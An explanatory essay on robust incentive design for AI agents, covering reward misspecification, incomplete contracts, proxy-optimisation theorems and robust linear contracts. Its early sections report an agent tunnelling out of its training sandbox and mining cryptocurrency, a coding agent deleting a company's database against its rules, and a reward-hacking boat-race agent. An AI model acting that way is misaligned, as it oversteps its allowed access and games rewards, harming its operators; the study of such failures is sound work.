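# Designing AI incentives that stay safe when the designer cannot list which outcomes are harmful

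## Why an incentive that omits a harm can fail

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by writing and running code, moving goods around a warehouse, or buying things. Its designers steer it with an incentive, usually a numerical reward that goes up when the agent does what they want. The reward includes only the outcomes that the designers thought of and found a way to measure, so an agent that pursues it hard enough may do damage that nobody thought to mention. Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists have worked on incentives for designers who know that their reward leaves out some harms but cannot say which. Their proposals include ways of rewarding the agent, penalties for changing things, and rules for choosing a plan by its worst case.

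*Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a harm in the training of ROME, an agent for software tasks. The developers were using reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, they found that the odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network to an outside machine that can give that machine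 a way back in past the firewall. It had also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The developers report lost computing capacity, higher bills, and legal and reputational exposure.

The task prompts did not include requests for tunnels or mining, and the tasks required neither. The coding tasks came with tests that checked whether the agent's software worked, but not what else the agent did with the processors. It is less clear why the agent mined. The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training by reward, but while the logs they describe show that the agent mined, they don't show what it gained. The developers responded by building training examples of unsafe situations, each with a model answer that avoids the problem. This should help with tunnels, mining and similar behaviour. It helps less with the general problem, because developers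 can only write examples of the kinds of harm they have thought of.

### The parties and the unknowns

In economics, an *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, who may be a person or an organisation. In contract theory the agent is usually a worker, but here it is usually an AI system, and the principal is its designer. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The *proxy reward* is the reward the agent receives, and *true utility* is how good an outcome is for the principal, including harms she never wrote down. ROME's proxy reward came from the tests, while its developers' true utility also depended on the electricity bill, the security of the network and their legal position. A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not require and the proxy reward does not mention.

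A principal who cannot write down her true utility may still be able to rule out some candidates. For instance, she may know that broken vases are bad without knowing how bad. The *utility set* is the collection of true utilities she has not ruled out, and in the vase case it has one member for each degree of badness she still thinks possible. If she could assign a probability to every member, she could choose the plan that does best on average. Often she has no probabilities she trusts, so she needs another rule. Under *maximin*, she picks the option whose worst case is best. *Regret* is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded under the same true utility. Under *minimax regret*, she picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The *guarantee* of a scheme is the lowest payoff it can give her in any case its assumptions allow. Getting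 a guarantee usually means giving up some performance, and the *price of robustness* is the amount she gives up compared with a designer who knew what she does not.

A designer who cannot list the harms could be in any of at least four situations, and an incentive scheme that works in one may be useless in another.

The designer may not know what the agent can do. ROME's developers had built a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the agent's code, but they did not anticipate that the agent would reach beyond it. They could have closed the gap if they had known about it.

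The designer may know every option open to the agent and still not know the agent's preferences. Two agents with the same reward can behave differently wherever the reward leaves them a choice, because training has given them preferences that nobody can predict. Similarly, someone designing incentives for a human worker doesn't know which parts of the job the worker dislikes.

The designer may be able to predict an outcome but be uncertain about her own utility for it. For example, she may foresee that a faster delivery route will make more noise outside a school, but be quite unsure how much weight to give that noise.

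Finally, the designer may not know enough about how the world works. Even if she would object to dead fish, she will not think to mention them in the incentive if she does not know that the cleaning fluid drains into the pond.

These situations need different remedies. A payment rule that works regardless of the agent's options may still assume that the principal can measure everything she values. A cautious rule for choosing among possible utilities may assume that she knows what each plan will do.

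### Why contracts leave things out

Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in contracts between people for decades. Their ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that a reward function has the same form because it assigns a value to every combination of state and action. A perfect contract or reward function would align the agent with the principal in all circumstances.

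In practice, no contract or reward function covers every case. The paper gives an example of a contract that looks complete: deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and receive $200. The parties surely did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract covers neither case. Some gaps arise because people cannot think of everything. Others arise because thinking and drafting cost money, a court could never verify the event, or nobody can describe it unambiguously. Reward design has similar gaps. Designers overlook side effects, decide that coding for one more contingency is not worth the engineering time, and value some things that nobody knows how to make a system learn. In one of the paper's cases, OpenAI rewarded an agent with the points in a boat-racing video game. The agent found that it could score highly by circling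 the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

Some gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may leave a question open because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later, or because they would rather have a judge settle it with better information. A designer who plans to revise the reward after watching the agent work does much the same. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of hoping for a complete one.

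Human contracts have many gaps, but they work as well as they do because law and custom add implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the job in a room with no obstacles, and now a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker on the same written terms would walk around it, because her employer may charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, other employers may hear of it, and she would feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, which makes it reasonable to sign an incomplete contract. The robot can't be sued and has no reputation to lose, so unless someone builds an equivalent of shame into it, it has no reason to avoid harms that the reward omits.

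The robot in that 2018 example has only a reward about boxes to guide it. Agents built on language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including its norms, and many of them would presumably walk round the vase, but they do not avoid such harms reliably. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups, in nine seconds and with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, in which nobody had told the agent to delete a database and it took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

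The agent did have a rule against destructive acts. According to its own later explanation, quoted by Gizmodo, the rule covered "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their code). Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but whoever wrote the rule very likely meant something broader, and a human engineer would have read it that way. The agent also admitted that it should have asked first. A language model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence of them, but the text does suggest that the model had learned the relevant norm but did not act on it. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions made this way so that customers can undo them. The delay works for any mistaken deletion, so it does not require a list of motives.

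Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that every robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. The agent would learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and would count that condemnation against them. They do not want designers to give the agent a fixed set of norms, which they consider as hopeless as writing the complete contract. They also think that a flat instruction to disturb as little as possible would be inadequate. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need at once, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. The diagnosis is persuasive, but the proposed remedy is still a research programme, with no guaranteed limit on the harm that could result when the agent predicts the norms wrongly.

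In contract economics, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts may do harm. For example, a teacher paid by her pupils' test scores will spend her time on test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Its designer may have to reward speed less strongly than she easily could, so that speed does not crowd out cooperation with other drivers, which she can reward only crudely. The result depends on scarcity. The teacher's hours are limited, so a stronger reward for one task draws time away from the others.

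### A model of what the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this scarcity mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and ask when fully optimizing an incomplete reward is harmful. In their model, a state of the world *s* is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the principal cares about. Her true utility *U* increases with every attribute. The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. *C* also increases with every attribute, so once the agent reaches *C*(*s*) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

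The principal gives the agent a proxy reward that increases with each of *J* attributes and depends on no others, where *J* is smaller than *L*, the total number of attributes. The agent changes the world gradually, always within the constraint. In the long run, it brings the proxy reward as close as it can to the highest value that resources permit, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. The principal knows nothing else about the agent's behaviour.

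These assumptions favor the proxy. Every attribute it includes is a real good, the agent observes it without error, and there is no loophole like the one in the boat race. Its only serious fault is that it leaves things out. The principal knows what she values but cannot convey all of it, so the model has no utility set. She cannot foresee, however, which of the many routes to a higher proxy reward the agent will take.

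Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the squares of the attributes at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As it optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls.

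A hypothetical example, with numbers that are not Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, illustrates the pattern. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0. The agent shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being, which the incentive omits, to revenue and engagement, which it includes.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True utility |
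|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The agent raises true utility up to the point of balance, where it is as high as these resources allow. By the late stage, the whole gain is gone. The final step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the proxy reward while lowering true utility by almost 2. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, because with these numbers every pair ends with a true utility of 14.14, below the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find an eventual loss for every pair in their own version.

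The paper's Theorem 1 proves that, in general, if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little more, spend the freed resources on something the proxy mentions, and score higher.

Their central result, Theorem 2, gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can drive true utility arbitrarily low. For any utility level *u*, take the set of all states that are feasible and at least as good as *u*, ignoring the floors. The condition is that this set is compact for every *u*, which here means that it contains its own boundary and is bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, then for every *u*, every incomplete proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute, there is a threshold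 such that if the attribute's floor lies below it, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility below *u*. The principal therefore cannot rule out any level of loss if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also establishes the converse, that if optimising an incomplete proxy always has this consequence, the condition must hold.

A state is acceptable if it is at or above level *u*. Because the set of feasible, acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy reward of any acceptable state. Slightly lowering an attribute the proxy omits, starting from that state, frees resources that can be used to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This increases the proxy reward, so some feasible state has a higher proxy reward than any acceptable state. In the long run the agent gets arbitrarily close to the maximum proxy reward, so it must eventually pass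 the highest acceptable score, and every state beyond that score is unacceptable. The proof does not depend on how the agent searches or how capable it is, so a better optimisation algorithm does not prevent the failure.

The compactness condition fails, for example, when utility and the constraint are both plain sums, so that resources convert one attribute into another at a fixed rate and the principal values them all equally. The agent can then keep trading diversity for revenue indefinitely without changing total utility. The set of acceptable states is unbounded, and the incomplete proxy does no harm. Harm requires the exchange to get worse as it continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility the principal gains per unit of resources spent on it. If the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, then, given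 two technical conditions on *U* and *C*, the compactness condition holds. Diminishing returns are so common in what people value that this seems to be the normal case.

The loss can be unlimited, though the recommender example doesn't show this. Its sum-of-squares constraint prevents any attribute from falling below −10, which limits the damage. The theorem requires a constraint function that always increases with each attribute, whereas a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. For an example of unlimited loss, take two attributes *x* and *y* whose sum may not exceed 0, and let utility be −*e*^(−*x*) − *e*^(−*y*), which falls faster and faster as either attribute decreases. At (0, 0) utility is −2. An agent rewarded only for *x* moves to (3, −3), where utility is about −20, then to (5, −5), where it is about −148, and stops only if *y* has a lower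 limit.

The harm from an omission therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. A feed with no diversity is poor, but it cannot get any less diverse, and a designer may be able to accept that. The theorem is alarming for omitted attributes that can fall a very long way, such as the security of a network or the health of the people nearby. It also describes only the long run, not when the decline begins, and a principal who stopped the recommender at the point of balance would have done very well with an incomplete reward. Finally, the theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. When an omitted good increases along with a rewarded one, as when users engage more because the community is thriving, the model is too pessimistic.

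### Freezing, switching off and updating

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then change the model in ways that let the principal gain. The simplest change is to require the agent to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. Suppose the proxy is the principal's true utility with those starting values filled in. Then proxy reward equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so any increase in proxy reward is an equal gain for the principal. This is their Proposition 2, and it follows almost immediately from the definitions.

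This assumption is hard to satisfy because the agent has to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has given it, which is close to the problem the principal started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, and note that existing attempts, which penalize an agent's overall impact, restrict changes to the state of the world as a whole. Holding the unlisted things constant can also leave little room for improvement. In the recommender example, with diversity and well-being frozen at 7 each, the constraint on the squares leaves just enough for revenue and engagement to stay at 1, so the agent cannot improve anything and true utility remains at 16. If the designers had named revenue and diversity instead, the agent could have moved those two to 5 each and raised true utility to 18.

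If the principal cannot freeze the omitted attributes, she might supervise the agent instead. In the next version of the model, she checks the state of the world at regular intervals, and each time she keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. By Proposition 3, if she decides by maximin, she should switch the agent off at once, for a gain of exactly zero. The agent might raise a mentioned attribute by 0.01 per unit of time while lowering an unmentioned one by 100. That would still increase the proxy reward, so it is consistent with everything she knows. Because the loss can be arbitrarily large relative to the gain, however soon she intervenes, some possible behaviour would already have left her worse off.

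Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", but it is useful because it shows that the problem with maximin is the list of cases it considers. If the list includes agents that destroy almost everything for almost nothing, the only safe agent is one that is switched off. To get any benefit from an agent, the principal needs a reason to exclude some of those cases.

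The argument assumes an *efficient* agent, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only in exchange for more of something the proxy mentions. More exactly, the agent never moves to a state if another feasible state would give at least as much proxy reward while keeping every attribute at least as close to its value before the move, and at least one attribute closer. The recommender can still reduce diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

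With an efficient agent, the principal can choose a proxy that does good, at least for a while, if she mentions the *J* attributes with the highest current sensitivity, meaning those where an extra unit of resources benefits her most. By Theorem 3, every efficient move that raises this proxy reward within some neighbourhood of the current state also raises her true utility. Any resources the agent takes from an unmentioned attribute go to a mentioned one, where they are worth more to her, and for small moves no other effect is large enough to reverse the gain. The sensitivities change further out, so she must inspect the state again and update the proxy before the agent leaves the neighbourhood. By Proposition 4, she can repeat this process and improve at each step, provided the agent moves slowly enough relative to how often she inspects the state.

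In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right proxy at the start, because both stand at 1 and a unit of resources adds seven times as much utility there as it does for diversity or well-being, which stand at 7. If the agent draws evenly on diversity and well-being, all four sensitivities become equal at a true utility of 20, and a principal who is watching will stop it there. If it draws only on diversity, Theorem 3's guarantee of improvement ends earlier, when the sensitivities of revenue, engagement and diversity become equal at a utility of about 19.4, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent reaches the best state.

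Its assumptions are demanding. At every inspection, the principal must know which attributes matter most to her at the margin, including how they compare with the ones she leaves out. She may be unable to put all of her concerns into one reward, but she must be aware of every harm. She must also see the state of the world in time. ROME's developers needed alerts from a separate security system, and recurrences over several runs, before they knew that their own agent was responsible. The agent must accept each new proxy, and the switch-off command, without resistance. It must also be efficient, a condition ROME did not obviously meet. Its developers reported that the tasks did not require the mining, so diverting processors to it does not seem to have helped ROME score better.

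The principal can also combine freezing with updating. At each inspection, the principal names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent trades between those two while holding all the others constant. This procedure converges to the best feasible state (Proposition 5). The recommender gets there in two rounds. Trading between revenue and diversity brings both to 5 and true utility to 18, and trading between engagement and well-being then raises true utility to 20. This stronger result requires the assumptions of both remedies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each remedy is hard to put into practice.

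### The courier example

Proposition 3 shows that a principal who reasons by the worst case is left with nothing, because the model lets her rule out so little. A smaller problem, in which she knows more, lets us compare rules for choosing under uncertainty. An AI agent delivering parcels in a residential district has three plans. It can do nothing, follow the Careful plan, which is slower and keeps to the roads, or follow the Fast plan, which cuts across lawns and blocks driveways. Each plan has a task value, which measures how well the agent delivers the parcels, and a disturbance, which adds up everything the agent upsets on the way.

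| Plan | Task value | Disturbance | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 1 | 6 − *w* |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4*w* |

The principal's true utility is the task value minus *w* times the disturbance, where *w* is the harm that one unit of disturbance does to her. She knows only that *w* lies between 0 and 8 and has no probabilities for the values in that range, so her utility set contains one possible true utility for each value. If *w* is 0, disturbance does not matter, and if *w* is 8, one unit of it outweighs the whole task value of the Careful plan. The proxy reward counts only task value, so an agent that maximises it takes the Fast plan whatever the value of *w*.

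The principal in this example has only one of the four kinds of ignorance, ignorance of her own utility. She knows which plans the agent has and what each will do to the district, and the agent will carry out whichever plan her rule selects. Unlike ROME's developers, she can also see all the side effects combined in one number before the agent sets out, so she never fails to notice them, though she is unsure how much they matter.

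## Paying a share of output when the agent's options are unknown

The designer in the courier example knows every plan open to her agent. ROME's developers did not know that their agent could open a tunnel out of its sandbox, and anyone who hires a capable agent should expect it to have some options they don't know about. Contract theory recommends that a principal who doesn't know all her agent's options pay it a fixed share of what she cares about, if she can measure it.

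The result comes from *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015), which set out to explain why such contracts are common in practice when textbook models tend to recommend more complicated ones. In the model, each action has a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output. Output is a nonnegative number measuring the principal's gain before she pays the agent. She sees the output but not the action. Her contract *w*(*y*) sets the payment for each level of output *y*, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. If two actions are equally good for the agent, it takes the one the principal prefers. She keeps *y* − *w*(*y*), and both sides are risk-neutral.

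The principal knows some of the agent's actions, including at least one whose expected output exceeds its cost. The agent may have any other actions as well, and she has no probabilities for them. She therefore judges a contract by its guarantee, meaning her lowest expected payoff over every set of actions that contains the ones she knows. Payments cannot be negative (*limited liability*), so she can withhold pay but cannot fine the agent. She is uncertain only about the agent's options. She knows her own utility, can measure it, and knows that the agent wants only pay net of cost.

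### What a share of output guarantees

Suppose a principal knows of one action the agent can take, which produces an expected output of 100 and costs the agent 25. If she were sure that the agent had no other productive action, she would offer it a quarter of the output. The agent would then receive 25 on average, just enough to cover its cost, and she would keep 75.

This contract is worth almost nothing to her once the agent may have other actions. The known action leaves the agent with zero, so it would rather take a free action that produces 1 unit of output and pays it 0.25, leaving her with 0.75.

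With a half share, the agent receives 50 from the known action and spends 25, so it can count on a net 25. It will switch to an unknown action only if that also leaves it with at least 25 after costs. Costs are never negative, so its expected pay from the unknown action must be at least 25. The designer keeps as much as she pays the agent, so she can also expect at least 25, even though she knows nothing about the unknown action except that the agent was willing to take it.

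The same reasoning works for any share α. The agent can count on 100α − 25, and the principal keeps (1 − α)/α times whatever she pays. Her guarantee is therefore

(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25) = 125 − 100α − 25/α,

which is highest, at 25, when α is one half.

| Agent's share | Agent can count on | Output of the worst unknown action | Guarantee | Principal's payoff from the known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
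| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The worst unknown action always requires no effort and pays the agent exactly what it could already count on. At a half share, that action has an expected output of 50, or strictly speaking slightly more than 50, because the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. An agent that takes this action halves the output to save itself effort, without intending harm.

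In this example, the principal gives up 50 for robustness, the difference between the surplus of 75 and the guarantee of 25. In general, if the known action has expected output *E* and cost *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*E*) and the guarantee is (√*E* − √*c*)². The loss is small when the known action costs little. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* uses an action with output 90 and cost 10, for which the best share is one third and the guarantee is 40, half of the surplus of 80. If the principal knows several actions, she should build the contract around the one with the largest √*E* − √*c*, which may not be the most productive. An action with output 49 and cost 1 would guarantee her 36, more than the 25 in the first example, although its surplus is 48 rather than 75.

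Relaxing two assumptions that look extreme changes the result little. The principal considers every possible set of extra actions, but the guarantee is the same if at most one extra action can exist. The model also lets the agent produce large outputs at no cost. Carroll shows that if the principal instead knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output, some linear contract is still optimal, though it may pay a fixed sum on top of the share.

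### Why a cleverer contract does no better

A bonus for reaching a target can guarantee the principal less than a plain share of output does. Suppose the known action always produces exactly 100, and she pays 50 whenever output reaches 60. The known action still leaves the agent with 25. The agent would also get 25 on average from a free action that produces 60 half the time and nothing otherwise. Under that action, the principal receives 30 on average and pays out 25, so her guarantee is only 5.

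A straight line from zero through the point where the bonus starts, an output of 60 and a payment of 50, is also a contract. It pays five sixths of output, which is never less than the bonus contract paid. This more generous contract raises the principal's guarantee to 11.7, because the agent can now count on 58.3 from the known action and the principal keeps one fifth as much as she pays. She can then raise her guarantee to 25 by lowering the agent's share to one half.

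Carroll's proof does the same for any contract. On a graph of pay against output, every action corresponds to a point given by its expected output and expected pay. These points all lie within the convex hull of the contract's curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it. The agent accepts only points where its expected pay is at least what it can count on. Among those, the worst for the principal lies on the region's left edge, where output is lowest for the pay. A straight line that touches the region there has the whole curve on or below it. In symbols, there are numbers κ and λ, with λ positive, such that

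*y* − *w*(*y*) ≥ κ + λ*w*(*y*) for every output *y*,

and the guarantee of the contract *w* is exactly κ plus λ times what the agent can count on.

If the principal adopts the line as her contract, the inequality becomes an equality. The line pays at least as much as *w* at every output level, so the agent is guaranteed at least as much as before and the principal's guarantee cannot fall. If the line pays something even at zero output, she can drop that lump sum and pay only a share of output, which saves money without affecting the agent's choice of action.

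The step to the edge of the region requires the unknown actions to be varied enough to reach that edge. A principal who was certain she knew all the actions would often prefer to pay only for the outputs that most strongly indicate effort. Carroll also shows that a principal who doesn't know all the actions gains nothing, in the worst case, by letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts.

### Drawing the share at random

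The proof covers contracts that the principal fixes in advance. The worst case for each contract is an action tailored to it. If she learned that the agent actually had a free action with output 50, she could pay nothing and keep all 50, since an unpaid agent is indifferent between free actions and picks the one she prefers. Carroll proves that for every possible set of actions, a principal who knew the set could beat the guarantee by at least some fixed margin. This suggests she might do better by being unpredictable.

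Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, work out the best way to randomise. The principal draws a contract by lot and shows it to the agent, which then chooses its action. Every contract in the lottery should be linear, so the case for paying a share survives. If *U*(α) is what the agent can count on at share α, the best guarantee is the maximum over α of

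*U*(α) / (−ln(1 − α)).

This is highest at a share α*. The principal draws a share between 0 and α*, and the probability that it is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*). In the example with output 100 and cost 25, α* is about 0.62 and the guarantee is about 38.2, up from 25. The drawn share exceeds one half about 28 per cent of the time.

The ratio between the two guarantees grows without limit as the cost of the known action approaches its output, but the absolute gain shrinks because both guarantees fall to zero. If the action costs 81 instead of 25, randomising raises the guarantee from 1 to about 4.7, out of a surplus of 19.

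The gain from randomising also depends on timing. Peng and Tang (2024), who found the same lottery independently in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, state that the agent's set of actions must be settled before the share is drawn. If the worst case can adapt to the share drawn, randomising is useless. The timing condition seems reasonable for a human worker with a fixed set of skills, but it is more doubtful for an AI agent that can write itself new tools once it has seen what it will be rewarded for.

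### When the agent searches

In Carroll's model the agent chooses once. Many tasks look more like research, where the agent tries one approach, sees the result and decides whether to try another. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu change only this part of the model in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (2025), and linear contracts are no longer optimal. Each project costs the agent something to investigate and yields a random prize. The agent can stop at any time and hands over one prize. The principal knows one of the agent's projects.

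Suppose the known project costs 25 and yields 200 or nothing with equal probability. Its surplus is 75, and an agent paid a quarter of output just breaks even on it. Now suppose the agent also has a free project that always yields 1. Once it has collected that prize, worth 0.25 to it, a success in the risky project would add slightly less than 50 to its pay. The expected gain from trying is therefore slightly less than the cost of 25, so the agent stops and the principal receives 0.75. Raising the share helps, but by this reasoning even the best linear contract guarantees the principal only 50.

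A *debt contract* does better. The principal takes everything up to a set level, here 150, and the agent keeps the rest. The agent earns 50 if the risky project succeeds, which on average covers its cost of 25, and the principal earns 75 on average. The agent has no reason to settle for the safe prize of 1, because it would keep none of it. Only a safe prize above 150 could tempt the agent, and the principal would then collect 150. Her guarantee is therefore 75, the whole surplus of the known project, and the price of robustness is zero.

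Durandard and colleagues show that every optimal contract in their model pays the agent nothing for prizes up to the known project's surplus. But the same debt contract fails badly if the agent chooses only once. The agent earns nothing from the known project, so it prefers a free gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 200, which pays it 0.5 on average and the principal 1.5. A searching agent would try the gamble first and return to the known project if it failed. A principal who uses debt must therefore know whether her agent searches or chooses only once. She must also want it to take risks, because the contract pays only for exceptional results, which is an odd incentive to give an agent whose failures might hurt someone.

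### Several tasks and unknown noise

Another line of work assumes that the principal knows the agent's options and the average signal that each level of effort produces, but not how the signals vary around that average. *Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo, 2024) proves that, under this assumption, a linear contract with a separate rate for each task is optimal in the worst case when each task either succeeds or fails. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a more general proof.

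The 2024 paper illustrates its proof with a contract that pays 2 for success at either of two tasks and 3 for success at both. An agent that succeeds at each task half the time earns an average of 1.5 if it always succeeds at both or neither, and 2 if it always succeeds at exactly one. The principal knows the average success rates but not which case holds, so she can't predict what the agent will find worthwhile. A contract that pays 1.75 per success gives an average of 1.75 in both cases, because linear pay depends only on the average success rates.

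This extends the case for linear contracts to a different kind of ignorance, a narrow form of not knowing how the world works. It doesn't cover tasks that nobody measures, because Zuo assumes that every task has a signal with a known average.

### Harms that the output leaves out

So far, the principal has cared only about output. Carroll does not consider harms outside output, so what follows about them is an inference from his model.

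Suppose that an action may also do unmeasured harm worth up to *H* to the principal. In the example with output 100 and cost 25, the free action that produces 50 might now also do the full harm *H*. The harm affects neither the agent's pay nor its cost, so the agent is just as willing to take the action, and the guarantee falls from 25 to 25 − *H*. Changing the share would not help, because the harm lowers every contract's guarantee by the same *H*. If *H* exceeds 25, the principal would do better not to hire the agent, and if *H* is unlimited, so is her possible loss. Sharing output protects her against an agent that produces too little, but it does not affect the agent's choice between two equally productive actions when one of them is harmful. In the courier example, an agent paid any share of task value takes the Fast plan, and if *w* is 8, the principal's true utility is −22.

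Limited liability reduces the benefit of measuring the harm. Let *H* be 21, and suppose the principal can observe the harm and subtract it from output. Net output can then fall as low as −21, where a plain share would require the agent to pay her. Since she cannot fine the agent, she has to promise it a sum in advance from which she can make deductions. The best contract of this kind pays the agent 5/11 of the amount by which net output exceeds −21. It guarantees her 15, which is more than the 4 she would have without the measurement but well below the original 25.

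If the agent could pay, she could do much better by what economists call selling the firm. The agent would pay her 75 and keep all the net output. The known action would then leave the agent with exactly zero. She would receive 75 whatever the agent did, and the agent would bear the loss from any measured harm. Robustness therefore reduces her payoff in Carroll's model only because the agent's pay cannot be negative. An AI agent has no money of its own, but a company that operates one and sells its services could pay up to the value of its assets.

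### Paying less for what can be measured

Contract theory has an older answer for principals who know that something important goes unmeasured, which is to weaken the incentive on everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supply the model behind the case of the teacher whose bonus for test scores crowds out creative work. The agent divides its effort *t* among several tasks and dislikes risk. The principal sees a noisy signal of performance and pays a rate for each part of it. The best rates maximise the joint surplus

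*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*αᵀΣα,

given that the agent chooses *t* to suit itself. *B* is the benefit to the principal and *C* the agent's cost of effort. The last term is the cost of exposing the agent to luck, which grows with its aversion to risk *r*, the pay rates α and the noise in the signals Σ. A task with a very noisy signal is expensive to reward, and one with no signal cannot be rewarded at all. When the agent's cost depends only on its total effort, the tasks compete for that effort as they do for the teacher's hours, so the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on its rivals.

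In the extreme case, a fixed wage is best. Suppose an agent on a fixed wage willingly works ten hours and divides them as the principal asks, and the principal's benefit is the product of the hours spent on two tasks. Five hours on each gives her a benefit of 25. If she can measure only the first task and pays a bonus for it, the agent moves all its hours there, and her benefit is zero even if the agent now works fourteen hours. The fixed wage avoids this but forgoes the extra effort. If she could measure both tasks, she could pay for seven hours on each and get a benefit of 49, before the cost of the bonus.

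Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than pay. The principal can give the measurable tasks to one agent with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. She can also forbid activities that compete with the work she wants, since "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run personal errands during office hours, while an official on a fixed salary needs stricter rules. ROME's sandbox was such a constraint, and it had a gap its developers did not foresee.

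Carroll's principal pays generously so that the agent will not prefer a shortcut, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's pays little so that the agent does not neglect work that isn't measured. Weak incentives are a good defence if the harm is a by-product of chasing the reward, as when a worker on piece rates ruins the machines. They do not prevent an action that the agent would take for its own reasons. They also depend on the agent doing something useful without being paid for it, as many people will. An AI system trained from scratch on a reward would learn nothing without one, although a model already trained on human writing can do a good deal of useful work before any reward is applied.

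### How far a training reward is a payment

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that designing rewards for AI is closely related to the principal–agent problem. But in Carroll's model, the payment that motivates the agent also costs the principal money. A training reward is only a number that the designer can double for free, so she has no reason to settle for the share that balances motivation against expense.

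His argument still gives the principal a guarantee if the reward costs her nothing. In the running example, an agent rewarded with α times output accepts only actions whose expected output is at least 100 − 25/α. Since she has no payment to subtract, this is also her guarantee. It is 50 when α is one half, 75 when α is 1 and 97.5 when α is 10. So making the reward proportional to output remains sound, and the designer should make it large compared with the agent's costs. This is good advice only if output includes everything she cares about. If it doesn't, Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning applies to this kind of strong reward.

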